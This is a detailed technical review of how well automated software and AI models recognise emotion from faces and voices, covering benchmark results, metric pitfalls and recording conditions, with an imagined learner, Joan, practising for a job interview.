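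The program scored above 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, for 11 of the 20 action units it covers. That is roughly the standard a human must reach to qualify as a coder. The program did best on parted lips (0.97) and also did well on brows, scoring 0.88 for raised inner ends and 0.86 for lowered brows. It did badly on several movements around the mouth: lip corners pulled down (0.48), tightened lips (0.42), stretched lips (0.40) and puckered lips (0.19). These movements were also rare in the material, which explains at least some of the low scores.

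The program reported raised lip corners in 202 clips and closed eyes in 355, while the coders found them in 96 clips and one clip. Much of this gap probably comes from the study's design, which used the software's highest score anywhere in a clip but had the coders judge a single still. A blink was therefore enough for the software to count the eyes as closed. A practice tool that reports the peak of each score over an answer would have the same problem, and over 90 seconds of speech nearly every score would peak at some point. Reporting the average score, or the share of time it is above a cut-off, is safer.

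The program's emotion labels matched the intended emotion in 79% of clips. It labelled every happy clip as happy, but only 51% of the fearful clips as fearful and another third of them as surprised. The reason is fairly obvious from the FACS guide, which lists six action units for surprise (raised inner and outer brows, raised upper eyelids, parted lips, a dropped jaw and a stretched mouth) and includes all six in its list for fear. Fear adds only lowered brows and stretched lips, and the program measures stretched lips poorly. Fear and surprise were also the pair that people tended to confuse in *Mapping the emotional face*, where viewers saw a face uncovered piece by piece. A nervous learner could therefore get feedback that she looked surprised.

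Smiles cause a different problem because people smile for many reasons. *Viewing Natural vs. Urban Images and Emotional Facial Expressions* describes an experiment in which human observers were better than FACET, another commercial program, at telling a happy face from one with a smiling mouth and unhappy eyes. FACET handled textbook expressions well but was unreliable on blended ones. An interview probably contains far more polite smiles than delighted ones, so a "happiness" score over a whole interview would mostly measure politeness.

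### Training on labelled pictures

A developer can also leave out the action units and train a neural network to reproduce the labels, such as "angry" or "happy", that people have given to pictures. The network can then use any detail in the picture, including details that FACS does not code, but nobody can say which movement led to a given label.

Programs of both kinds, and mixtures of them, were on the market by 2020. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of these products and 14 people on 937 short videos. In half of the videos people posed one of Ekman's six emotions, and in the other half they reacted to scenes from films and television. The human observers chose the expected label for 72% of the videos and the programs for 54% on average. Emotient's FACET did best with 62%, followed by FaceReader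 with 57%, Microsoft's service with 53%, and MorphCast, which still sells emotion analysis, with 49%. The two best programs came close to people on the posed videos, but most programs did worse on the spontaneous ones.

Those are old versions, and the spontaneous half of the test was weaker than it sounds. The people who compiled the database labelled its videos by their own subjective judgement. Of the 470 videos, 196 showed happiness and only three showed anger, so a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 42%. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how well the software detects spontaneous anger, which is what Joan's tool reported.

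In 2026, Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tested newer systems on four collections, two of posed photographs and two of short clips of actors speaking. The table gives the share that each system labelled correctly.

| System | Posed photographs, Polish actors | Posed photographs, Dutch models | Speaking actors (RAVDESS) | Speaking actors (CREMA-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 10 | 96.2% | 98.7% | 36.8% | 14.9% |
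| DAN, a neural network trained on the AffectNet pictures | 86.7% | 90.9% | 60.5% | 48.7% |
| FaceLLM, a language model adapted to faces | 74.8% | 78.4% | 44.1% | 43.5% |
| Guessing | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.7% |

The photographs confirm the accuracy that Noldus states in its manual, but the clips show that this accuracy does not carry over to video of people talking. FaceReader's CREMA-D result should be treated with caution. It is below guessing, and the program's F1 for happiness fell from 84% on RAVDESS to 27% on CREMA-D, where every other system stayed above 60%. The researchers had joined all the clips into one long file for processing, and a timing error between clips and labels could produce this pattern. The 37% on RAVDESS is also low, but it is a better guide to the program's performance on speaking faces.

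DAN did best on the speaking actors, but its scores depended on the training pictures. The researchers also tested a version of the same network trained on a different collection, RAF-DB, and it scored seven to ten points lower on all four tests. A supplier who names the network but not the training data has therefore left out important information.

### Why posed photographs flatter a system

The compilers of the Polish photographs chose 30 actors from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience and how actively their faces moved. Independent judges then rated the pictures, and the compilers kept the 210 on which the judges agreed most and whose emotions looked strongest and purest. A test on these pictures measures how well a program recognises faces that almost nobody could misread. For the Dutch set, 119 psychology students who watched the original videos averaged 81%, while FaceReader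 scored 98.7% on the stills. The program's higher score shows that it is very good at one style of picture, not that it judges people better than the students do.

Learners' expressions are seldom that strong. *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* found that software scores rise steadily as a face moves from neutral to the full expression, so a slight frown gets a low score even when viewers would notice it. Dupré and colleagues cite a test of CERT, the forerunner of FACET, in which accuracy fell from 89% on intense, stereotypical expressions to 21% on subtle ones, while human observers' accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%.

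Speech also uses the muscles that form facial expressions. To say "p", "b" or "m", a speaker presses the lips together, which FACS also lists as part of an angry face. An "oo" puckers the lips, an "ee" stretches them, and an open vowel parts them and drops the jaw. Parted lips and a dropped jaw appear in the guide's patterns for all of Ekman's six emotions except happiness. A still photograph of a silent actor has none of these speech movements, but most frames of Joan's 90-second video do.

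A system that labels each frame separately and then takes the most common label, as Salas-Cáceres and colleagues had to do with their video clips, cannot distinguish a mouth opened to say a vowel from one opened in an emotional expression. Their study doesn't separate the effect of speech from that of weaker expressions or unfamiliar recordings, so we don't know how much of the fall from 99% to 37% is due to talking. Developers can test their own tool for this problem by asking about 20 volunteers to read a neutral text aloud, such as printer instructions, and counting how often the system reports an emotion. Almost every report would be a false positive caused by speech or by the reader's ordinary face.

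Some developers now model the mouth separately, as in the system described in *Lightweight audio-visual sentiment analysis with dynamic mouth-state modeling and multimodal LLM benchmarking*. A simpler precaution is to restrict the feedback to the brows, which FaceReader measured well and which speakers don't need to move to form speech sounds. But speakers also raise their brows for emphasis, so the tool should describe the movement without naming an emotion.

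### Asking a language model about a face

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a multimodal language model a question such as "Which of these seven emotions is this person expressing? Answer in one word." The model has learned from huge numbers of pictures and texts, and it will answer about any emotion that has a name. Early results were mixed. *GPT as Psychologist* (2024) found that GPT-4V recognised action units accurately but did not accurately name the overall expression.

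A year later, the scores on posed pictures were high. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* used NimStim, a set of 672 photographs of 43 actors posing eight expressions. According to the summary in EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o chose the intended label for 86% of the pictures (a kappa of 0.83), Gemini 2.0 Experimental for 84% (0.81) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 74% (0.70). GPT-4o and Gemini matched human judges overall. All three models did best on happy faces and worst on fearful ones, which they mislabeled as surprised 36% to 52% of the time.

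The same GPT-4o did poorly on ordinary pictures. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 images from four standard test collections. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 61.6% correctly. GPT-4o labelled only 22.9% correctly and GPT-5 23.2%, because they tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. This is a problem for a practice tool because "neutral" looks like a real result. A learner with a cheap webcam might read week after week that she shows no emotion, when the picture was too blurry to judge. The tool needs a separate answer for "picture too poor to judge", and the developer has to check that the model uses it.

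The wording of the prompt also changes the result. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tried five prompts on five small open models, and the gap between the best and worst prompt was about eight points for most models and over 20 for one. No prompt was best for every model. The published scores use the best prompt for each test, chosen after seeing the results, so a developer who must choose one prompt in advance should expect slightly lower scores.

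Their models didn't always keep to the permitted words, so the researchers used a dictionary to convert other answers into the seven categories. "Determined", "confused", "bored" and "embarrassed" all became neutral, "stern" became anger, and "nervousness" became fear. This was a reasonable way to score a test, but in a practice tool it would remove the most useful answers, because a learner can act on "bored" but not on "neutral".

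An October 2026 study shows that the method of reading the answer can decide whether a model seems useless or expert. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, worked with 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, each from 0 to 7. The creators of this benchmark had concluded that general models were on average little better than guessing. But their prompt had demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that saw three had to invent 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of about 0 under that prompt and 0.43 under one without the demand. (This is a weighted kappa, which punishes large disagreements more than small ones.)

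Instead of giving the model a list of emotions, Hallmen and colleagues asked one yes/no question per emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. They focused on the five emotions on which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. Eleven open models averaged 0.425 agreement with an expert when they wrote out their ratings, and 0.553 when the researchers used the probabilities. About half the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and half from using the probability instead of the written answer.

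All eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. Only one model beat the average of three experts, which was slightly better than the models' mean (0.563 against 0.543). Across all 40 emotions, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.20. For "interest", a word interview tools often use, their agreement was no better than chance, so these portraits cannot show whether a model recognises it.

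The probabilities can be very small. For one portrait in which three of the four experts saw elation, the model's probability of "yes" was 0.011. That looks like a firm no, yet it was higher than the probability for 84% of the other portraits. The number is meaningful only in comparison with many other faces, so a tool that uses this method needs a bank of rated recordings of the kind of learner it serves, and it should never show the raw probability to anyone. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which open models provide. On real photographs of posed expressions, the gain was small and varied from model to model, and the study did not include moving or speaking faces.

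Newer models still misread many faces. AIMultiple, an industry-analysis site, tested twelve models in 2026 on 70 images, five times each, and they scored from 51% to 67%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, but no two models differed by more than chance could explain, and the best score on the same images in January had been 69%. With only 70 images, a score of 67% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 56% and 78%. Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised every happy face and 90% of the disgusted ones, but only 18% of the angry ones. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 30% of the angry faces. As a rough comparison, people in *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation* recognised 93% of unmasked angry faces, although the pictures were different. A tool built on either model would probably recognise smiles reliably but seldom notice that a learner looked annoyed.

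### One model compared with a panel of people

Joan will face a panel, so the relevant comparison for impressions is with a group of viewers. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which a person picks one of four words for each of 36 photographs of the eye region. GPT-4o got 90% right and people averaged 71%. On a newer version with more diverse faces, the scores were 83% and 62%. The older test dates from 2001, so GPT-4o's training data may have included its items, but that is a less likely explanation for the score on the newer version.

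Akben and colleagues then formed groups of between five and 90 and took the most common answer in each. Groups of people clearly beat groups made up of separate GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups with ten people to every run of the model did best. This is probably because people make different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, while repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistake. GPT-4o's scores varied very little from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 14 for people. Replacing ten human raters with ten runs of the same model therefore gives something close to a single opinion. The model's answer is still worth adding to a human panel's, as the mixed groups show.

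An answer that differs from the majority may also match how some viewers see a face. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) examines the errors that the open models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 share with some human raters of video. A developer can apply the same idea to her own tests by keeping separate counts of wrong answers that at least two raters gave and those that none gave. For Joan's 12 seconds, "determined" belongs in the first group and "disgusted" in the second.

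### Recording conditions

FaceReader 7 requires a picture of at least 640 by 480 pixels, a close and complete frontal view of the face, and even light from the front. Skiendziel and colleagues obtained their 79% accuracy under stricter conditions, with two panel lights, a camera at a fixed distance, no jewellery and hair out of the face. Learners often work in less controlled settings, such as a kitchen with a window behind them, so accuracy may be lower for them.

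Poor light or image quality can prevent software from finding the face. In well-lit recordings, this rarely happens. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues ran a modern detector on 564,785 frames of speaking actors, and it missed the face in 100 of them, mostly black frames at the end of videos. An older, simpler detector missed only 1,153. Missed faces therefore can't explain FaceReader's low scores on those clips. But according to the same study, FaceReader gives a frame an emotion label whether or not it has found a face, which becomes dangerous in a dark room. A buyer can test for this in a minute by covering the camera and checking whether the tool still reports an emotion.

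None of these studies changed the camera angle, the frame rate, the compression or the wearer's glasses while keeping everything else the same. The mechanisms are easy to guess, though, and each affects particular movements:

- A head tilted down, or a camera above the eyes, can make the brows look lowered when no muscle has moved.
- Heavy frames hide the brows, and reflections on the lenses hide the eyelids.
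- A surgical mask, which Joan might well be wearing if she practises at work, hides every movement of the lips and jaw. What remains is a poor basis for any emotion label, and the tool should decline to give one.
- Compression smooths away fine wrinkles, and coders use wrinkles to identify many action units.
- A low frame rate misses brief movements. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* samples 16 evenly spaced frames per clip, which is plenty for a few seconds. Spread over Joan's 90 seconds, it would be one frame every 5.6 seconds, and a one-second smile would have about an 18% chance of being in any of them.

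The size of each effect is easy to measure. A developer can take 50 practice recordings, make copies that are darker or more compressed, or that have fewer frames, and run the originals and copies through the same system. The performances are identical, so any change in the emotion scores is an error due to the recording. To test camera angle, the developer can film one answer with two cameras at once. Glasses are harder to test because the wearer has to answer twice and will not perform the same way both times, so that comparison needs more people. If a condition changes the label for more than a few percent of clips, the tool should not judge recordings made under it, or should at least tell the learner how to fix the problem, for example by moving a lamp.

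### What a neutral baseline corrects

Some people look stern even when their faces are at rest. The usual remedy is to record the learner's neutral face first and score later frames by how much they differ from it. FaceReader 7 calibrates on two seconds of video, from which it picks the image that its model of the face fits best.

If Joan's low brows give her an "angry" score of 0.35 at rest, a score of 0.40 during an answer is only 0.05 above her normal. A tool with a fixed cut-off of 0.30 would flag her in every session, but one that compared her score with her own baseline would not. Using a baseline would help people like the participants whom Choi and colleagues had to exclude because the software mistook the shape of their eyes or brows for emotion.

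In the one direct test, by Skiendziel and colleagues, calibration raised FaceReader's accuracy from 79% to 80%. It corrected two of the 80 angry clips but caused an error on one sad clip that had been classified correctly. The test could hardly have shown a larger gain, because the participants posed strong expressions, which outweigh any peculiarity of the resting face, and the researchers scored no neutral clips, where a stern resting face would cause the most errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much calibration would help with a learner who barely moves her face. A builder should test calibration on neutral recordings and count the false warnings with and without it.

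Calibration has limits that better testing won't remove. In FaceReader it changes the emotion labels but not the action-unit scores, so it doesn't help a tool that gives feedback on single movements. The two-second baseline is silent, and a second baseline of the learner reading something dull aloud would probably help more with a talking face. The learner may also be tense when she records the baseline, and the tool would then treat tension as her normal state. A baseline that keeps updating during the session has a similar flaw, because a scowl that lasts for 20 minutes gradually becomes her baseline.

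The larger difficulty is that an interviewer who has never met Joan has no baseline for her. If her resting face looks stern, strangers may well find her stern, and correcting for this makes the estimate of their impression less accurate. Calibrating to the resting face suits a tool that tells a learner how her expression changed during an answer. A tool that claims to predict how strangers will see her should use the uncorrected face, and its builder should check its predictions against the impressions of strangers who have seen nothing else of her.

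## Estimating emotion from the voice

Software can easily detect that Joan's voice got louder while she told her story about the doctor. Judging whether she also sounded irritated is harder, because that depends on how she normally speaks, what she was saying and who was listening, and a model that names the emotion has only a few seconds of sound.

### What software measures

Speech software usually starts with pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and voice quality. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second, measures each frame, and summarises the measurements over a phrase or a whole answer.

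| Measure | How software computes it | How it could change without any emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How often the vocal folds vibrate, in cycles per second (hertz) | Joan asks a question, and her voice rises at the end |
| Loudness | The energy of the sound, in decibels | She leans towards the microphone |
| Pace | Words or syllables per second | She knows the answer by heart |
| Pauses | The number and length of silent stretches | She is trying to remember a date |
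| Voice quality | Roughness, breathiness, and small irregularities such as jitter and shimmer | She has a cold |

Older systems turned these measurements into a fixed list of numbers for each clip, such as average pitch, pitch range and variation in loudness. Researchers often added mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on the lists. A developer can trace such a system's output back to, say, a rise in pitch. But an average over a clip discards most of the timing, and the older systems did badly on recordings from outside the laboratory.

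### Models pretrained on unlabelled speech

Newer systems learn their own features, in two stages. First, developers take thousands of hours of speech with no emotion labels, hide short stretches of it, and train a neural network to identify what is missing from the sound on either side. In wav2vec 2.0, the network identifies the hidden stretch among a set of decoys. In HuBERT, it predicts which of a fixed set of sound types the stretch belongs to. WavLM uses HuBERT's task but adds background noise and other voices to the recordings. Developers then attach a small classifier and train it on clips with emotion labels, sometimes adjusting the large network as well. The large network already represents speech in detail, so this second stage needs far fewer labelled clips than training a network from scratch.

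The choice of pretrained model greatly affects how well a system recognises emotion. Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, trained the same kind of classifier on several pretrained models and tested it on eight emotions in podcast speech. The macro-F1 was 0.178 with wav2vec 2.0, 0.274 with HuBERT, 0.313 with WavLM and 0.366 with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They suggest that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT did poorly because their pretraining data was people reading aloud, while Whisper's included varied, noisy and spontaneous speech. That is plausible, but OpenAI also trained Whisper to transcribe speech, so its features probably carry more information about the words.

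Adding pitch back in as a separate input raised the macro-F1 of the best combined system only from 0.401 to 0.407, presumably because the pretrained features already contained most of the pitch information. But people can't read pitch from those features, so a pitch graph beside an emotion label, like FaceReader's action units, probably doesn't show why the system chose that label.

### Why arousal is easier to hear than valence

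People who are worked up tend to talk louder, faster and at a higher pitch, whether they are delighted or furious. The sound of a voice is therefore a fair guide to arousal, but listeners often need the words to know whether the speaker is pleased. This fits the earlier finding that raters of acted dialogues agreed well about arousal but not about much else.

Unlike the voice, words predict valence better than arousal. In *Lessons Learnt*, Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025) gave a text model only the transcripts of podcast clips. Its concordance correlation (CCC) with human ratings was 0.51 for valence and 0.32 for arousal.

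With pretrained speech models, the gap between arousal and valence scores has closed or even reversed. In *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a WavLM system given only the sound scored 0.653 for arousal and 0.700 for valence. The most likely explanation is that such models pick up some of the words along with the tone. Adding the transcript still raised the scores by 0.016 for arousal and 0.033 for valence.

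A system with a good overall valence score can also be poor at telling similar clips apart, which matters for coaching. The best system that Tzeng and colleagues built had a CCC of about 0.68 over the full range of clips. When they split the clips into three bands by how pleasant people had found them, its CCC within the most unpleasant band was 0.06. Scores always fall when the range is narrow, but this one is so low that the system could hardly tell a slightly unpleasant clip from a very unpleasant one. If Joan practises the same difficult answer five times, such a system could not reliably tell her whether the fifth attempt sounded less unpleasant than the first.

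### The 2025 challenge on natural speech

The best evidence about spontaneous speech comes from a competition at Interspeech 2025, a speech-technology conference. The competition used MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast recordings that a laboratory at the University of Texas at Dallas cut into short clips. Interspeech gives its total length as over 324 hours. At least five crowd workers judged each clip. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), the workers chose a main emotion from a list of nine, including "other", and could add secondary ones such as "frustrated" or "concerned". They also rated arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7.

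*MATER* (2025) reports that competitors received 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers and 31,961 development clips from another 714. The test set had 400 clips for each of eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. As usual, the organisers left out clips without an agreed label.

The training clips were far less balanced than the test, with 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 fearful ones. A model trained on them unchanged will label clips neutral too often. Lertpetchpun and colleagues corrected this by training the model on equal numbers of clips for each emotion, which raised its valence score on a balanced set from 0.557 to 0.733.

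| System | Macro-F1 on the official test |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | about 12.5% |
| Organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned WavLM | 32.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues' entry | 39.8% |
| Dutta and colleagues' entry, fourth of 166 | 41.8% |
| The same system after its training had finished | 44.0% |

The last two rows come from *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), whose final score was the best anyone had published on this test. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single system with a macro-F1 above 0.4 beat more than 95% of the submissions, whereas the best entry in a similar 2024 competition reached only about 0.35.

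The baseline's CCC on the official test was 0.639 for arousal and 0.623 for valence. The winning entry, by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, reached 0.683 and 0.642, and Tzeng and colleagues had the best valence score, at 0.695. On Test1, an older, larger test set from the same podcasts, the baseline scored 0.670 for arousal and 0.653 for valence. Its dominance score was 0.604 on Test1 but only 0.478 on the official test, a difference larger than any of the gains over the baseline given above. A buyer therefore can't compare the scores of two suppliers who used different test sets.

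In *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, the organisers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), identify combining audio and text as the most effective approach. The table shows where the transcript helps, using Dutta and colleagues' F1 scores (in percent) for each emotion on a balanced set of development clips.

| Emotion | Sound only | Transcript only | Five models voting |
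|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 62.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Sadness | 51.5 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| Anger | 50.6 | 37.1 | 51.5 |
| Surprise | 37.3 | 33.5 | 42.8 |
| Neutral | 37.1 | 20.5 | 40.3 |
| Disgust | 31.5 | 37.3 | 36.1 |
| Fear | 16.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| Contempt | 13.7 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Happiness and anger are easier to recognize from the sound of speech, while disgust, fear and contempt are easier to recognize from the words. These last three also have the fewest training clips, so the result may reflect the training data as much as the voices themselves. An interview coach would care most about fear, the category nearest to nervousness, but even the combined system recognized it poorly.

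One clip in eight in the test was angry, and the anger score was about 0.5. If missed cases and false alarms were equally common, half of the clips labelled "angry" were not angry. The share of false labels would be higher in an interview, where anger is rarer.

### Acted speech

Accuracy figures of 80% or 90% in brochures usually come from tests on acted speech. Actors record the same sentences in different emotions, so any difference between the clips must come from the voice. The RAVDESS dataset, for example, has recordings of 24 professional actors, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) cautions that their performances may lack the complexity of everyday speech.

 

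The largest recent comparison is *VoxEmo*, by Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an open language model that accepts sound, on one collection of recordings at a time and tested it on held-out clips from the same collection. The average macro-F1 was 66.0% for acted collections and 40.1% for natural ones, such as podcasts, talk shows and television. Macro-F1 was 91.1% on the acted collection CREMA-D and 29.2% on MSP-Podcast.

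Some scores on acted speech are an even poorer guide to how a tool will perform with learners, whose voices will be new to it. The same model scored 99.9% on TESS, which contains only two speakers. Zhang and colleagues split such small collections at random, so the model was tested on the same two voices it had trained on.

We can't attribute the whole gap to acting, because these collections differ in other ways too. *AffectDF* (2026) points out that, in one such pair, the acted recordings also have read sentences, a studio and a handful of speakers, while podcasts vary in all of these. Older figures deserve extra caution. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites a finding that about 81% of papers on IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted dialogues, had results that others could not reproduce, mainly because each team split the recordings into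 training and test clips differently.

### Whether a model uses the sound or the words

General audio language models accept any question about a recording, which makes them attractive to developers of practice tools. In October 2026, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues tested six open models on 3,113 podcast clips without extra training (*Audio System One Model*). Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.160 to 0.311, while a fine-tuned WavLM reached 0.333. The best system, a small model that the researchers built and gave both the audio and a transcript, reached 0.402. These clips are not the official challenge test, but the result suggests that emotion in natural speech was about as hard to recognise in late 2026 as it had been a year earlier.

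The language models' probabilities were worse than their labels. Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared the probabilities with how listeners had divided their votes. A baseline that gave every clip the same probabilities, based on how common each emotion is, matched the votes more closely than any of the six models did. This is another reason not to show learners raw probabilities.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best of the six, kept 84% of its score when it was given only the transcript, without the sound. On 17 collections whose sentences give no clue to the emotion, the best language model scored 0.281 and the study's own sound-only model scored 0.419. On four collections whose sentences do reveal the emotion, the language model scored higher, at 0.550 against 0.494. So these models rely mostly on the words, and a supplier who advertises "voice analysis" may be selling an analysis of the transcript.

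Prompts can also make a model rely more on the speaker's words. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the speech before naming the emotion, its score on CREMA-D fell by 46.7 points, because the actors say the same sentences in every emotion. The same request improved its results on six of the seven collections of natural speech.

A model's written explanation for an emotion label doesn't prove that it used the speaker's voice. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) describes a clip that all six human raters heard as fearful, but Gemini 3 labelled it happy and gave a reason. A buyer can test a tool by recording someone saying "I asked him to check the dose again" once calmly and once sharply. If the tool gives both recordings the same result, it is relying on the words and not the delivery.

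### Scores on new recordings

A developer who can't afford to label learners' recordings may train a model on a public collection and hope that it also works on learners' speech. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with four English collections. Each row of the table shows one version of Qwen2-Audio, and the figures are macro-F1 in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on CREMA-D (acted sentences) | Tested on IEMOCAP (acted dialogues) | Tested on MELD (television) | Tested on MSP-Podcast |
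|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The model that scored 91% on actors scored 26% on podcasts. Unfamiliar material does not fully explain the drop, because the version trained on podcasts (bottom row) did far better on actors absent from its training data than on other podcast clips. Natural speech was hard for every version, partly because its labels are less certain. The collections also differ in the number of emotion categories, from four to eight. Accuracy therefore depends more on the test recordings than on the model.

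Training on natural speech doesn't always help either. When Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure on a second model, Audio Flamingo 3, training on podcasts lowered its score on CREMA-D by 23 points.

One system's results can vary widely. Bellver-Soler and colleagues measured an average macro-F1 of 0.667 for emotion2vec+ across 21 collections, the highest of any system, but its developers had trained it on data that included 17 of those collections. On the podcast clips it scored 0.235.

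New recordings also have new raters, whose judgements may differ from those used as training labels. Tavernor and Mower Provost therefore looked for similar raters when they applied their podcast model to two collections of acted dialogue and one of monologues by 28 students. The language may change too. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) examines this effect with English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts rated using the same procedure.

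### One clinic, four accuracy figures

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three free systems on 65 clips of conversations at a hospital in Shenzhen. Each clip lasted 5 to 50 seconds and came from a different patient or family member. Trained researchers sorted the clips into six categories, with up to six ratings per clip, and a clinician settled the category where agreement was worst. Two of the systems, SenseVoice and FunASR, gave identical answers on every clip, so the study in effect compares two systems.

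| Label | Clips | Raters' agreement (kappa) | Clips SenseVoice found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38 | 0.351 | 37 | 97.4% |
| Sad | 9 | 0.315 | 0 | 0% |
| Happy | 6 | 0.760 | 3 | 50% |
| Fear | 5 | 0.076 | 0 | 0% |
| Surprised | 4 | 0.013 | 0 | 0% |
| Anger | 3 | 0.230 | 0 | 0% |

SenseVoice was right about 40 clips. The study reports four accuracy figures for this one set of answers:

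- **61.5%** is the plain share of correct clips, 40 out of 65. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 38 out of 65, or 58.5%.
- **87.2%** comes from treating each emotion as a separate yes/no question and averaging the six accuracies. SenseVoice found none of the three angry clips, but it correctly left the label "angry" off the other 62, so its accuracy for anger is 62/65, or 95%. Each of the 25 wrong clips counts as an error for only two emotions, the one it should have had and the one it got. That makes 50 errors in 6 × 65 = 390 questions.
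- **92.5%** is the same average with more weight on rare emotions. This sounds stricter, but the rare emotions have the highest yes/no accuracies, because there are so many clips that don't show them.
- **24.6%** gives each clip a weight according to how rare its emotion is. This works out the same as averaging the recall column: (97.4 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6. Answering "neutral" every time would score 16.7%.

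The last figure is the useful one for a coaching tool because it shows that the system detected almost nothing except neutral speech. Yeung and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and their figures imply that SenseVoice labelled 61 of the 65 clips neutral. They call the 61.5% "unweighted accuracy", but Zhang and colleagues use that term for average recall, which is 24.6% here. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of clips behind each label and recalculate the scores.

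The human ratings limit what the study can show about the system. The raters hardly agreed on fear (kappa 0.076) or surprise (kappa 0.013), so a system that missed these clips may have missed nothing that most people would hear. The raters did agree on happiness, and the system found only three of the six happy clips. That is a real failure, but the sample is very small. The six categories also fit patients poorly, because worry and pain have no obvious place among them.

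The third system, emotion2vec+, labelled 36 clips correctly, two fewer than labelling every clip "neutral" would have. The recordings contained hospital noise and Mandarin spoken with regional accents. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, which may cause errors in a system that treats pitch as a sign of emotion.

### Recording conditions

**Microphone.** Loudness in a recording depends on both the speaker and the distance to the microphone. In a room with little echo, halving the distance adds about six decibels, so Joan's lean towards the laptop could register as a raised voice even if she spoke no louder. Many laptops also adjust the recording level automatically, making quiet speech louder and loud speech quieter. A headset keeps the distance constant. Without one, a tool should report changes in loudness within an answer and avoid comparing loudness between sessions. In the Shenzhen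 clinic, the clinician wore the microphone, so the patients' voices reached it from further away.

Background noise can mask breathiness and quiet syllables, and noise-removal software can also remove faint vocal cues, as Yeung and colleagues warn about their own recordings. Training can help a little. A study listed in the US National Science Foundation's public-access repository trained one model to clean up speech and recognise emotion at the same time. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the model's macro-F1 was 3.7% better than the original baseline's.

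**Call compression.** A traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Most voices have a pitch below that range, so software has to reconstruct it from the overtones, and much of the detail that makes a voice sound breathy is above it. Video-call software also compresses sound, and may fill short gaps when data goes missing. The scores in this section come mainly from studio, podcast, television and online recordings, so they are poor evidence of how well a tool will analyse sales calls. The tool's developer can run clean practice recordings through the call system and compare the results before and after, as with the darkened copies of a video. Jitter and shimmer are most likely to change, because they depend on tiny differences between one vibration and the next.

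If the synthetic interviewer's voice comes out of Joan's laptop speakers, the microphone will record it too, and the tool may score the interviewer's tone as hers. Headphones prevent this. In group exercises, the software has to work out who spoke when, and any mistake gives one learner feedback on another's voice. It is best not to score stretches where two people talk at once.

**Clip length.** The clips in MSP-Podcast last about five and a half seconds on average, and the challenge systems cut off anything beyond 10 or 15 seconds, so they may process only the opening of Joan's 90-second answer. Very short clips also cause trouble. Whisper takes 30 seconds of sound as input, and developers normally fill the rest with silence. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues removed this silence, their model's average score on unfamiliar collections fell by 0.047, but shortening the window to 10 or 20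 seconds lowered it by only 0.009. It is safest to cut the answer at pauses into pieces about as long as the training clips, and to check the scores again after any change to the cutting.

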